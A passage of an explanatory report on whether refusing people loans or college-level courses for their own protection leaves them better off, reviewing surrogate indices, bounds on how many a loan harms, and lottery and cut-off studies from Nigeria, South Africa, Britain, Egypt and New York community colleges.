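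Even a lottery may not provide the evidence that a protective refusal would need. In the Nigerian experiment, the comparison group faced the lender's usual threshold, so applicants above it could borrow whichever group they were in. The lottery therefore provides little evidence about what would happen to them without a loan. A lender would normally expect these applicants to be profitable, so only a protective rule would turn them away. The experiment is much better evidence about whether to approve people the lender used to reject.

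The gap can widen once a lender starts using its welfare score. If it refuses everyone with a negative score, it stops learning how such people fare with a loan. Some of them might have done well, perhaps because the economy has improved since the experiment, but the lender would have no new cases to show this. It can avoid the problem by continuing to approve a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse.

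### Predicting two years from three months

A lender that wants to know how a loan affects people after two years has to run its experiment and then wait two years. By then, its prices or customers may have changed. The lender can instead use a surrogate outcome, an early measure used in place of a long-run outcome it has not yet observed.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang devised a way of combining several early measures into one forecast, which they call a surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes its use in industry, where companies run many short experiments and want to know their lasting effects. The analyst starts with older records that contain both the early measures, S, and the long-run outcome, Y. From these she estimates

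μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the average long-run outcome for people with early measures S and features X. She then runs a new experiment, collects only the early measures, and uses the formula to predict each person's long-run outcome. The difference between the average predictions for the two groups is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose older records show that each extra point of well-being at three months goes with 0.4 extra points at two years, while each extra $100 of debt at three months goes with 1 point less at two years. In a new lottery, the loan raises well-being at three months by 5 points and debt by $300. The index then puts the loan's predicted effect at two years at 0.4 × 5 − 3 = −1 point. The lender could cite this predicted harm as a reason to refuse applicants, even though borrowers feel better at three months.

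*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what must be true for this to work. The new experiment must be a fair comparison, which a lottery ensures, and all of the loan's effect on the long-run outcome must pass through the early measures, an assumption known as surrogacy. If two people have the same features and the same results at three months, knowing which of them got the loan must not help the analyst predict how they will be doing at two years. The courier's case could easily violate this assumption. If his employer lays off everyone without a working motorbike in the fifth month, the loan saves his job, but nothing in the three-month survey shows that effect.

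The method also assumes comparability, meaning that early and late outcomes have the same relationship in the older data as in the new experiment (*Many Hands Make Light Work*, 2026). Records from salaried bank customers may be a poor guide to people who borrow by phone to pay the rent, and records from before a recession may be a poor guide to any borrower once it has begun.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early measures, because a hidden cause may affect both those measures and the long-run outcome. For example, someone with a supportive family may be in better spirits at three months and also better off at two years. In the older records, good spirits will then seem to do more lasting good than they really do, and the index will overstate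 the long-run benefit of a loan that cheers people up. In a bad case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measure but worsens the long-run outcome. The error can also make a loan look worse than it is. If people in the older records were in debt because they had fallen ill, the index will attribute to debt some of the harm that illness caused.

Companies have checked the method against what later happened, with fairly good results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) covers product experiments at Netflix. When the index indicated a statistically significant improvement, a direct measurement after two months agreed 79 percent of the time. The index picked up 65 percent of the improvements that the direct measurement found. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, the index's estimates of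 an average effect on revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. A rule for choosing customers that used only the early revenue figures did not do detectably better than existing practice.

That last result suggests it would be risky for a lender simply to treat well-being at three months as its forecast for two years. The successes are also hard to apply to lending, because they concern viewing and revenue, and mostly average effects across many customers. For a protective refusal, a lender needs an index that is accurate for a narrow group of applicants, over a longer period, and for an outcome as broad as how someone's life is going.

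### How many people does the loan harm?

Suppose a lender overcomes all these problems and knows the exact average effect of a loan on people with the woman's recorded features. It still won't know how many of them the loan would harm, because nobody can observe the same person both with the loan and without it.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that, outside some special cases, even unlimited data cannot settle the number. The most that data can do is put limits on it. Take an outcome with two values, such as whether someone is up to date with her bills in two years. Among people who share the same features, let μ₀ be the share who are up to date without the loan and μ₁ the share who are up to date with it. Then

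max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

Suppose 60 percent of people are up to date without the loan and 50 percent with it. The loan lowers the share by 10 percentage points and harms between 10 and 50 percent of people. Both of the following groups of 100 people would produce the same experimental results.

| | Fewest people harmed | Most people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date only without the loan (harmed) | 10 | 50 |
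| Up to date only with the loan (helped) | 0 | 40 |
| Up to date either way | 50 | 10 |
| Behind either way | 40 | 0 |

If the first column is true, refusing all 100 people protects ten of them and leaves the rest no worse off, at least on this measure. The case for refusing is much weaker if the second column is true, because refusal then protects 50 people but harms 40 others. The lender could not learn from any experiment of this kind which column is true.

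More informative features narrow the range. Suppose they split the 100 people into two groups of 50. In one, 90 percent are up to date without the loan and 50 percent with it. In the other, 30 percent are up to date without it and 50 percent with it. The overall figures are still 60 and 50 percent, but the share harmed must now lie between 20 and 40 percent. The lender can also stop refusing the second group, whom the loan helps on average. Some people in each group may still be exceptions to the group's average.

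Kallus applied the method to an experiment in France in which unemployed people got job counselling from either a public or a private provider. Switching from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Without information about the job seekers' characteristics, the results were consistent with the switch harming nobody. Once Kallus included those characteristics, the results showed that the switch must harm some people. The method gives limits on how many people are harmed, but Kallus notes that it is impossible to identify them.

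A similar argument works for outcomes with many possible values, such as income. If 40 percent of borrowers end up below some level of income, but only 30 percent of people without the loan do, then the loan must have harmed at least 10 percent. Fava (*Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, 2024) used machine learning to tighten such limits and applied them to five trials of microcredit, small loans mostly intended for poor households. The original trials had found no average effect. Fava estimated that the minimum share of people who would have been better off without the loan ranged from 2.8 to 26.0 percent across the trials, and the minimum share who benefited ranged from 2.9 to 26.1 percent.

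These results give some support to both sides of the argument over protective refusals. Some borrowers would have been better off if the lender had refused them, but others gained from the same loans, and a lender that refused everyone would have harmed them.

### How predictable are people's lives?

Fava's limits get tighter the more accurately a model predicts how people will fare with and without the loan. In the ideal case, the two predictions don't overlap, and the lender knows that the loan would harm everyone with those features. Research on predicting life outcomes suggests that lenders' predictions are far less accurate than this.

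*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which was only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

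Prediction was generally poor beyond those six outcomes too. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, training thousands of models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Household income was one of the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.53. For the typical outcome, complex models improved R² by only 0.01 over a model that used a single variable.

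Suppose again that well-being varies by about 20 points from person to person. A forecaster who guesses the average for everyone will typically be wrong by 20 points. With an R² of 0.03 the typical error falls to 19.7 points, and with an R² of 0.53 it falls to 13.7. Both errors are larger than the loan's predicted effect on the woman who needs rent money, which was a loss of 7 points.

The study may understate how well a lender could predict outcomes. It predicted six years ahead, mostly for teenagers, and outcomes that concerned only a parent were easier to predict, with a median R² of 0.11. Scales that combine several questions were also more predictable than single questions, which favours using an index of well-being. Cantrell and colleagues did not test some of the newest methods, such as models trained in advance on many different tables of data, which might do better.

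*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that included newer methods and far more data. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams worked with a detailed survey, others with government records covering about six million people. The best model using government records identified 64 percent of the people who went on to have a child, and 55 percent of the people it picked out had one. A large language model and a transformer, the type of neural network behind such language models, did no better than an older method based on decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people brought little improvement.

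Part of the difficulty was chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure to estimate the highest F1 score any model could reach, where 1 is perfect. For the survey, this maximum was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best survey model reached 0.76, so better data or methods could still improve predictions somewhat, but not make them perfect.

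With a large enough lottery, a lender could still establish that a loan lowers well-being by an average of 7 points among people with the woman's features, even if it could not predict how any of them would be doing in two years. It could then truthfully tell her that people with her features do worse with the loan on average, but not that she will do worse herself.

The applicant may also know things that would improve the forecast. In the Dutch survey, a model that used just people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64, and only 38 percent of the submitted models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the strongest models on the survey without those answers, accuracy dropped substantially. Having a child is more a matter of choice than most of what happens to a borrower, so plans probably matter less in lending. But a lender's records would not show that the woman's landlord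 has agreed to wait, or that the courier has a job to go back to once his motorbike works.

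## Does being refused a loan leave people better off?

Lenders rarely find out what happens to the people they turn away. To learn whether refusal left those people better off, researchers need to compare them with similar applicants who got the loan, and they have done this in two ways. Some have persuaded lenders to approve applicants by lottery. Others have used a method economists call regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above a lender's cut-off with those who scored just below it, since the two groups should differ in little except whether they got the loan.

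Both methods mostly measure effects on applicants close to the cutoff for approval. The lenders in these studies set that cutoff to avoid losses, so few if any of the refusals were meant to protect the applicant. But being refused a loan affects someone's rent or job in much the same way whatever the lender's motive, so the results are still the best guide to what a protective refusal would do.

### Lotteries in South Africa and Nigeria

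*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African lender that charged an annual rate of 200 percent on four-month loans. The median loan was $127, about 40 percent of the median borrower's monthly income. Loan officers divided the first-time applicants they had rejected into hopeless and borderline cases. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the 787 borderline applicants for approval. The officers had financial reasons to be cautious, and they approved only 53 percent of those selected.

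Six to twelve months later, interviewers who knew nothing about the experiment surveyed 626 of the households. The applicants the computer had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to be working than the rest, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. They also seem to have earned more. These figures count everyone the computer picked, including those who never got a loan, so the effect on borrowers was roughly twice as large.

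All the applicants had jobs when they applied, so the loans probably helped people to keep work rather than to find it. Many households in the survey had borrowed to pay for transport, and Karlan and Zinman think the money got people through setbacks that would otherwise have stopped them getting to work. The lender had rejected these applicants as bad risks. They repaid in full slightly less often than its usual new customers (71.5 percent against 76.4 percent), but the loans still seem to have made money.

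But approval also worsened a combined measure of depression and stress by 0.15 standard deviations, mainly because of stress, although the result was on the edge of statistical significance. It is unclear who was affected. Karlan and Zinman found the harm among women. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary from a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports no significant effect on women, and more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men. The sample was small to split by sex because a software fault had made interviewers skip these questions for many people.

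Critics of expensive credit often worry about debt traps, in which people keep borrowing to repay what they already owe and eventually default. Karlan and Zinman looked for signs of this in credit records about one and two years after the applications. Approved applicants were more likely to have a credit score, and approval made no difference to the scores of those who had one. The journal version, *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), also concludes that the loans brought borrowers significant net benefits.

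In the Nigerian lottery, approval also improved well-being over about three months among people the lender would otherwise have refused. Björkegren and colleagues ruled out large effects, good or bad, on income, spending and the ability to cope with setbacks.

The gain in well-being is surprisingly large for such small loans. The first loan averaged about $15, and total borrowing over the three months averaged $56. Björkegren and colleagues describe the effect as large even compared with those of cash grants and other anti-poverty programmes that cost 10 to 20 times as much. The lottery also varied the maximum size of the first loan, from about $3 to $36, and a higher limit had no detectable effect on well-being. Perhaps it helps just to know that one can borrow in an emergency, which is close to the explanation the researchers favour.

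The survey may also have made the loans look better than they were. The lottery covered 46,937 people, but the main analysis includes only 1,618 of them (about 3 percent), who had answered a text message inviting them to a phone survey. The response rate was slightly lower among people with automatic approval, and the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for that. Reweighting would not remove the bias if contented borrowers were more willing to talk than borrowers who had defaulted and wanted to forget about it.

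The trial suggests that refusing loans to people with low credit scores did not leave them better off in the first three months. The researchers say they cannot tell what happens over longer periods or to long-term customers.

In *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, Park, Blumenstock and Robinson (2022) found three studies with rigorous results on borrowers' welfare, including the Nigerian one. In Kenya, phone loans helped households cope with a sudden loss of income. In Malawi, the effects were modest. None of the studies found statistically significant harm. The reviewers caution that these loans came from major providers and that fraudulent lending apps are common elsewhere.

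### Payday loans in Britain and America

Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018) reached a different conclusion using British data in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* They matched records of almost every payday loan made in the UK in 2012 and 2013 to the borrowers' credit files, and studied 735,192 first-time applicants. The average loan was £260 for 17 days, at an annual rate of around 500 percent.

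Applicants just above a lender's cut-off were 45 percentage points more likely than those just below it to get a payday loan from some lender within a week. The gap was less than 100 points because some people above the cut-off failed other checks and some people below it borrowed elsewhere. To isolate the effect of the loan itself, the researchers used the ratio

effect of a loan = (jump in the outcome at the cut-off) ÷ (jump in the chance of getting a loan at the cut-off).

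For example, if people just above the line are 14 percentage points more likely to miss a payment, the loan raises that risk by 14 ÷ 0.45, or about 31 points, for people whose loan depended on which side of the line they were on.

Gathergood and colleagues found that taking out a loan made borrowers 31 percentage points more likely to miss payments on other debts six to twelve months later. Borrowers were slightly less likely to fall behind in the first two or three months, but their risk then rose and stayed higher for the rest of the year. They also became 13 percentage points more likely to exceed their overdraft limits, and their credit scores fell by about 26 points.

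The share of borrowers' debt in default rose, even excluding the payday loans, so they were having more trouble repaying. Some of the rise in missed payments might still be due to borrowers having more accounts with payments to miss, since people who got a payday loan went on to apply for more credit cards and personal loans.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of refusing a small, expensive, short-term loan like the one the applicant wants. On average, people near the cut-off did better over the year if the lender refused them, at least according to their credit files. Those files contain no information about rent, so if a loan saved someone from eviction, Gathergood and colleagues could see a credit card payment she later missed but not that she had kept her home. They acknowledge that a loan can be worth having in an emergency even if it causes trouble later. They also found, with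 a less reliable method, that the harm was smaller for people with better credit scores.

Melzer's *The Real Costs of Credit Access* does cover rent. It used geographic differences in the availability of payday loans in the United States and found no sign that access relieved hardship. Households with access had more difficulty paying their rent, mortgages and utility bills. These results concern access to lenders rather than approval of an application, but they count against the idea that British borrowers were using the loans to keep their homes.

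Other American results are mixed. Gathergood and colleagues cite work by Skiba and Tobacman which found that payday loans led more people to file for bankruptcy. *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences*, by Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman, matched a payday lender's applicants to national credit files and found that the loans had no statistically significant effect on credit scores. Both results could be true, because the applicants' credit histories had been very weak for a long time and their scores may have had little further to fall.

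Some researchers found that payday loans helped people cope with disasters and financial emergencies. Several found that when American states banned the loans, people bounced cheques, used expensive overdrafts or missed payments. Someone who can't get a payday loan still has the problem that made her want one, and her next best option may also be costly.

A smaller British study, by Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, found that applying for a payday loan lowered people's credit scores whether or not they got it, and that getting the loan did not lower them further. The study covered one lender, which had about 2 percent of the market and made six-month loans, and the researchers could not see whether refused applicants had borrowed elsewhere. If they are right, a refused applicant's credit score falls even though she doesn't get the money.

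### "For the best"

Britain has capped the price of payday loans since January 2015. Interest and fees cannot exceed 0.8 percent of the loan a day, and total charges cannot exceed the amount borrowed. The Financial Conduct Authority expected lenders to stop serving some customers because lending to them would no longer be profitable, and it judged that these people would be better off on balance. It reviewed the cap two years later. For its *High-cost credit* (2017), researchers surveyed 1,800 people who had recently got a payday loan, had recently been refused one, or had stopped using them. Of those refused, 63 percent said it was "for the best".

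This figure measures people's opinions after they were refused, though a lender looking for one number to justify refusing people would probably choose it. Someone who was refused a loan can only guess how her year would have gone with it. She may also have come to accept a decision she couldn't change. Elsewhere in the review, the FCA wrote that these people believed they were better off as a result of the refusal. That is more specific than "for the best", but it still describes only what they believed.

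The borrowers in the same survey were about as content as the refused applicants, with 61 percent happy with their decision to borrow and 30 percent regretting it. People probably tend to become content with whatever happened to them. For both groups to be right about their own lives, lenders would have to have been very good at refusing the people loans would hurt and approving the people loans would help. Comparing how the two groups were doing would not show the effect of refusal either, because the refused applicants were poorer to begin with. Their incomes averaged £15,900, against £20,400 for the borrowers. To measure an effect, the FCA would have needed to ask people just above and just below an approval cut-off the same questions about their lives.

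Sixty percent of refused applicants did not borrow from anyone else. About a quarter turned to informal sources such as friends and family, and 15 percent took out another form of credit. Although 20 percent had wanted the loan to pay a bill, only 1 percent said they had missed a bill because they didn't get the loan. The FCA found little sign that people were turning to illegal lenders, though it noted that people who do so are hard to reach and reluctant to talk. These answers suggest that most refusals did no great harm, but they don't show that the refusals left people better off.

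The FCA also compared first-time borrowers' credit records with what their earlier histories would have predicted. People who borrowed in late 2014 were 6 to 8 percent more likely than expected to have a bad credit event, such as a missed payment. The risk was about the same after the cap came in, even though the typical cost of a loan had fallen from over £100 to around £60. This agrees with Gathergood and colleagues, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the FCA supplied their data and two of the three researchers worked there at the time.

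### Why the results differ

| | South Africa | Nigeria | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loan | $127 for four months | $15 for four weeks | £260 for 17 days |
| Annual rate | 200% | 195–287% | around 500% |
| Measured after | 6–12 months; credit scores up to 27 months | about 3 months | up to 12 months |
| Main measures | work, income, hunger, mental health, credit scores | well-being, income, spending | credit files |
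| Effect of getting the loan | more work, less hunger, perhaps more stress; scores unchanged | better well-being; no significant change in income or spending | brief relief, then more missed payments and lower scores |

Timing could explain why loans appear to have worked out better for borrowers in Nigeria than in Britain. The Nigerian survey took place about as long after borrowing as it took for British borrowers' initial relief to turn into trouble. If Nigerian borrowers followed the same path, the researchers called them when the loans looked most helpful. Timing does not explain the South African result, because borrowers there were doing better than refused applicants in the same months after applying that British borrowers were falling behind.

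The results also depend on what each study measured. If a loan saves someone's job but leads her to miss a credit card payment, she would count as a success in the South African survey and a failure in the British credit files. But both teams looked at credit scores, and only the British scores fell, so some of the disagreement must come from differences in the loans, the borrowers or the places where they lived.

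The British loans were the most expensive, but the risk of a bad credit event did not fall when the cap made them much cheaper, and the FCA concluded that price was probably not the main cause. The repayment schedule may matter more. South African borrowers had four months to repay in equal instalments, while most British borrowers owed everything within about a month and took out about six loans a year. South African borrowers may also have had more to gain, if a lost job was harder to replace. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Only the size of the first loan has been tested on its own, in a lottery in Nigeria, and it made no difference.

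Trials of microcredit, which usually offers bigger loans at lower rates, have mostly found small average effects, good or bad. In *Microcredit Impacts*, Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman studied the expansion of a Mexican lender that charged 110 percent a year. After an average of 27 months, they found no transformative effects on any of 37 outcomes. J-PAL's *Microcredit impacts and limitations* reports that none of seven such trials found a significant effect on average household income.

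A lender therefore can't apply a finding from another market to its own customers. The hypothetical applicant faces interest of 18 percent a month, much as a Nigerian borrower would, on a loan that closely resembles a British payday loan. The Nigerian trial suggests that refusing her would make her unhappier this spring, while the British study suggests that approving her would leave her behind on other debts by the winter. To find out whether either or both of these are true of its own customers, the lender would have to run a trial and follow people for at least a year.

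### Do borrowers see it coming?

It is harder to say that borrowers are making a mistake if they know they may end up taking one loan after another and still want the first. American regulators disagreed about this when they wrote a rule for payday lenders and then revoked it.

Björkegren and colleagues compare their results with those of Allcott and colleagues (2021), who found that inexperienced payday borrowers in the United States underestimated how much they would borrow in future. That error shrank with experience. The Nigerian applicants instead overestimated their future borrowing. On average they put the chance that they would borrow from the lender in the next 30 days at 62 percent, but only 42 percent did. Some of them may have wanted to borrow and been turned down, in which case they misjudged whether the lender would approve them, not whether they would want a loan.

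Borrowers often know little about the terms of their loans. Park and colleagues report that only a third of potential borrowers in Malawi knew the interest rate or the due date, or were aware of late fees. When researchers there taught a randomly chosen group of customers about the loans, both demand and repayment rose.

These findings support helping first-time borrowers understand what they are taking on, but they are weak grounds for refusing experienced borrowers, who seem to predict their own borrowing fairly well. They also cover only people's predictions of how much they will borrow, and someone who correctly expects to take out six loans this year can still be wrong about how those loans will affect her.

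### Large loans in Egypt

The best case for protecting borrowers from their own requests comes from a trial among small businesses in Egypt. In *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023) worked with the Alexandria Business Association, a non-profit lender that normally let customers increase their borrowing by up to half each time they repaid a loan. Loan officers nominated customers who they thought could handle much more. Those who were interested applied for at least four times their previous loan, and a credit committee checked that they had already repaid at least three loans. A lottery then gave the 1,004 successful applicants either about four times their previous loan or twice that loan. Interest was 14 to 17 percent a year, far below the rates in the other lotteries.

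Researchers interviewed the owners about 20 and 30 months later. Average monthly profits were 9 percent higher with the bigger loans, a difference that could be due to chance. But the effect varied widely among owners. Before the lottery, the owners had rated their agreement with 50 statements about their personalities and taken tests of reasoning, memory and financial knowledge. Bryan and colleagues trained a model on half the sample to predict who would gain from the bigger loan, tested its predictions on the other half, and repeated this with 100 different splits. The bigger loan raised profits by 55 percent of the control group's average in the quarter of owners predicted to gain most, and cut them by 52 percent in the quarter predicted to gain least.

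The second group lost about 8,200 Egyptian pounds a month, or $630 at the exchange rate then. Their businesses were 7 percentage points less likely to survive, and each employed about two fewer people. Their mental health may also have suffered, but that result was not statistically significant.

These owners had asked for the money, and everyone responsible for judging whether they could handle it had said yes. The lender would not have noticed a problem in its own accounts either, because every borrower in the trial repaid in full, if sometimes late, and the bigger loans were profitable. Default can lead to prison in Egypt, which may be why people repaid even when their businesses were failing, although the lender had agreed not to seek prison for anyone in the trial. A lender that limited the bottom quarter to smaller loans would give up income to protect those owners and their employees.

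The data lenders routinely collect, such as sales, profits, age and past loans, would not have identified these people. When the model used only this data, the researchers found no statistically significant differences in who gained. Adding it to the personality and test data made the predictions worse.

Loan officers did no better when asked about 293 of the borrowers before the lottery. They expected the bigger loan to raise the risk of default for 46 percent of the owners who would gain most from it, but only 28 percent of those who would lose most. The officers earned bonuses for avoiding defaults, so they had learned to look for that risk. When asked whose revenue would grow, they favored the owners who would gain most, but only slightly.

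The owners who lost money were more likely to agree with statements such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later". Bryan and colleagues suspect that they were too optimistic. An optimist with a modest loan takes a risk that a more cautious owner would avoid, and it often pays off, but with a large loan he might take on something he can't manage, such as a second restaurant across town. This would explain why the people who did worst with the bigger loan did relatively well with the smaller one. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but have not fully tested it.

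Nobody in the trial was refused a loan. Even the control group got twice their previous loan, more than the lender usually allowed. So the results support offering some people a smaller loan than they asked for, but they are no evidence that those people would be better off with no loan. If anything, they suggest the opposite, since the bottom quarter did well on the smaller loans.

Even the smaller claim is uncertain. The 52 percent loss has a standard error of 23 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 97 percent. Some owners in that quarter may well have gained. The sample was made up of experienced borrowers chosen by loan officers, so the results may not hold for first-time applicants.

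The personality questions might also stop working once lenders used the answers to decide who got a loan. When the owners filled in the survey, they had been promised that their answers would not affect the lender's decision. An applicant who wanted a large loan and knew how the scoring worked would have a reason to deny acting on impulse, and Bryan and colleagues raise the possibility of such manipulation. When they repeated some of the questions in later surveys, the answers had changed too much to show what people had been like at the start. A lender would be limiting someone's business for years because of answers she gave in a single survey.

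### Choosing whom to refuse

The Egyptian results show that a model can sometimes separate people whom a loan will help from people whom it will hurt. The Nigerian welfare scores used far less information. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* estimates that a different lending rule would have raised average customer welfare by 11 percent if the lender gave up 0.1 percent of profit, and by about 61 percent if it gave up 1 percent. Both estimates come from the same three-month survey and do not cover longer-run effects.

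If the lender gave welfare and profit equal weight, it would turn away some profitable customers. Its profits would be 27 percent lower than with a weight of 0.1 on welfare, and average welfare would be almost 300 percent higher.

The lottery barely changed how much profitable customers borrowed, so it is weak evidence for rejecting them, and a low welfare score for one of them is mostly guesswork. Automatic approval increased borrowing by about 11,700 naira ($30) among applicants below the lender's threshold, but by only about $3 among those above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

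A lender that selects customers for profit has no good grounds for telling the people it refuses that they are better off without a loan. In a study of three lenders, Athey and colleagues found that selecting for profit would exclude more women and poorer households, with an unclear effect on borrowers' incomes. A lender could have kept roughly the same mix of customer incomes by selecting for profit only within each income band, but it would have given up about half of the extra profit from selecting on profit alone.

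Almost all of this evidence concerns people whom lenders were inclined to refuse or would have been glad to refuse. A protective rule makes a difference when the lender wants to lend and the customer wants to borrow, and none of the lotteries described here refused such customers a loan altogether. A lender could run such a lottery by taking applicants who meet all the usual criteria but have low welfare scores, refusing half of them at random, and comparing how the two halves were doing two years later. The refused half would include people who needed the money, so the lender would have to tell people about the lottery before they applied.

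## Do placements and benefits chosen by prediction beat what people ask for?

American two-year community colleges have come closer than lenders to randomly refusing people something they would otherwise have got. They admit almost anyone who has finished high school, but many make students they consider unprepared take remedial courses before starting college-level English or maths. These courses cost tuition and earn no credit towards a degree. Colleges justify the requirement partly as a way to protect students from failing courses they could have passed with more preparation. In a large experiment in New York, a lottery decided whether some students had to take the remedial courses.

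### Students moved up and students moved down

Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, studied 12,526 new students at seven colleges in the State University of New York system. The colleges had been using a standardised test to decide who needed remedial work. The researchers built a risk score for each college, which used test results, high-school grades, years since leaving school and similar records to predict whether a student would earn at least a C in the college-level course. A student went straight into that course if

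P(C or better | college-level course, X = x) ≥ t.

Teachers at each college set the cut-off to keep the pass rate unchanged. A lottery then assigned each student to placement by the new score or by the test alone.

The score placed 49 percent of students in a higher-level English course than the test would have, and 6 percent in a lower one. In maths, it placed 15 percent higher and 8 percent lower. Students in the group placed by the score earned 0.56 more college credits on average, attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits and saved about $150. Pass rates hardly changed. The score was also the better predictor. Students who qualified for a college-level course only by the score passed it at least 10 percentage points more often than those who qualified only by the test.

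So prediction did better than the old test, but neither took account of what students wanted. Most of the students whose placement changed under the score were placed higher than the test would have placed them. The few who were placed lower are the most relevant to protective refusals.

The Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness, a research partnership, ran the New York experiment and a second one in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The latest follow-up, *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024), combined the two experiments and tracked 29,999 students at 12 colleges for nine semesters. The researchers knew where both methods would have placed each student, so they could identify the students whose placement depended on the lottery.

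| | English, moved up | Maths, moved up | English, moved down | Maths, moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students compared | 6,411 | 3,673 | 740 | 944 |
| Completed first college-level course, if placed by the test | 37.1% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 30.3% |
| Change under the new method, in points | +7.6 | +8.1 | −7.0 | −3.4* |
| Earned a degree or certificate, or transferred to a four-year college, if placed by the test | 21.4% | 33.5% | 15.9% | 22.2% |
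| Change under the new method, in points | +1.6* | +1.5* | −5.1 | −0.9* |

*Not statistically significant.

The students moved up were more likely to complete the course and earned about two more college credits. The students moved down in English did worse on both measures. Their chance of finishing a qualification or transferring fell from about 16 percent to 11 percent. Because this estimate is based on only 740 students, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 percentage points. The maths results point the same way but could be due to chance.

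All the students who were moved down were in New York. Because of the damage there, the researchers designed the second experiment so that the new method could only move students up.

The colleges enforced these placements by computer, which blocked students sent to a remedial course from registering for the college-level one unless they got through a special appeal. For anyone who wanted the harder course, this was a refusal, and the experiment shows that such refusals did harm on average. Neither method asked students which course they wanted, though, so some of those moved down may have been glad of the extra preparation. The harm may have fallen mostly on students who wanted to go straight in, or mostly on those who didn't care, and the data can't show which.

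### How a refusal can be wrong when the prediction is right

The score's low predictions for the students it moved down in English were right. When the test let them into the college-level course anyway, only 37 percent completed it within four and a half years, although some of the rest never signed up. But they still did better than similar students who had to take a remedial course first, of whom only 30 percent ever completed the college-level one. A college that looked only at the 37 percent figure could wrongly conclude that letting students try the course had hurt them.

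Taking a remedial course first gives a student another point at which she might drop out. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance of passing the college-level course if she goes straight into it, and a 55 percent chance if she finishes a remedial course first. If only 60 percent of students like her finish the remedial course and go on to the college-level one, her overall chance by that route is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33 percent. She is better off starting with the college-level course, even though she probably won't pass it by either route.

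Bergman and colleagues also examined placing students by predicted benefit. They used a causal forest, the method behind the Nigerian welfare scores, to estimate how college-level placement changed the credits earned by different kinds of students, using data on those whose placement the lottery had decided. Placing each student in the course where they were predicted to gain most would send 90 percent to college-level maths and 94 percent to college-level English. In maths, 63 percent of students would get a different placement from the one the risk score gave them.

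Like the courier, a great many of these students look like bad risks but would gain from the chance. However, the forest was trained only on students about whom the two methods disagreed. Both methods sent 62 percent of maths students in the combined sample to remedial courses, and no lottery tested whether those placements were right. The estimate for those students is therefore extrapolated from stronger ones. Credits are also a narrow measure of how someone's life is going, and the experiment did not measure later earnings.

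Litschwartz and colleagues attribute the gains to letting more students into higher-level courses rather than to matching students to courses more accurately. If accuracy were the reason, the students moved down should have gained as well, because the same method placed them, but they lost. Students with high-school grades below a B average benefited from moving up at least as much as students with better grades.

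For the colleges' students as a whole, the new methods had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Most students would have had the same placement either way, and the losses of those moved down offset some of the gains of those moved up. In *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, Kopko, Daniels Sarica and Cullinan found a lasting rise in the share of all students in New York who completed college-level English, but no evidence of a rise in maths after the first term. In a separate brief, *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, Kopko and Daniels Sarica advise colleges to give each student the highest placement possible.

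One college in the New York experiment also provided a rare measurement of the selective labels problem. Almost every student there qualified for college-level courses under at least one of the two methods, so the lottery produced course results for nearly every kind of student. Bergman and colleagues compared a model trained on these results with one trained only on students whom the test would have let in. The two were about equally accurate in maths, but in English the average squared error was 0.23 for the first model and 0.39 for the second. Giving every student a 50 percent chance of passing would produce an error of 0.25, so the second model, trained on the usual kind of records, did worse in English than a guess made without any information about the students.

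### Extra help instead of a refusal

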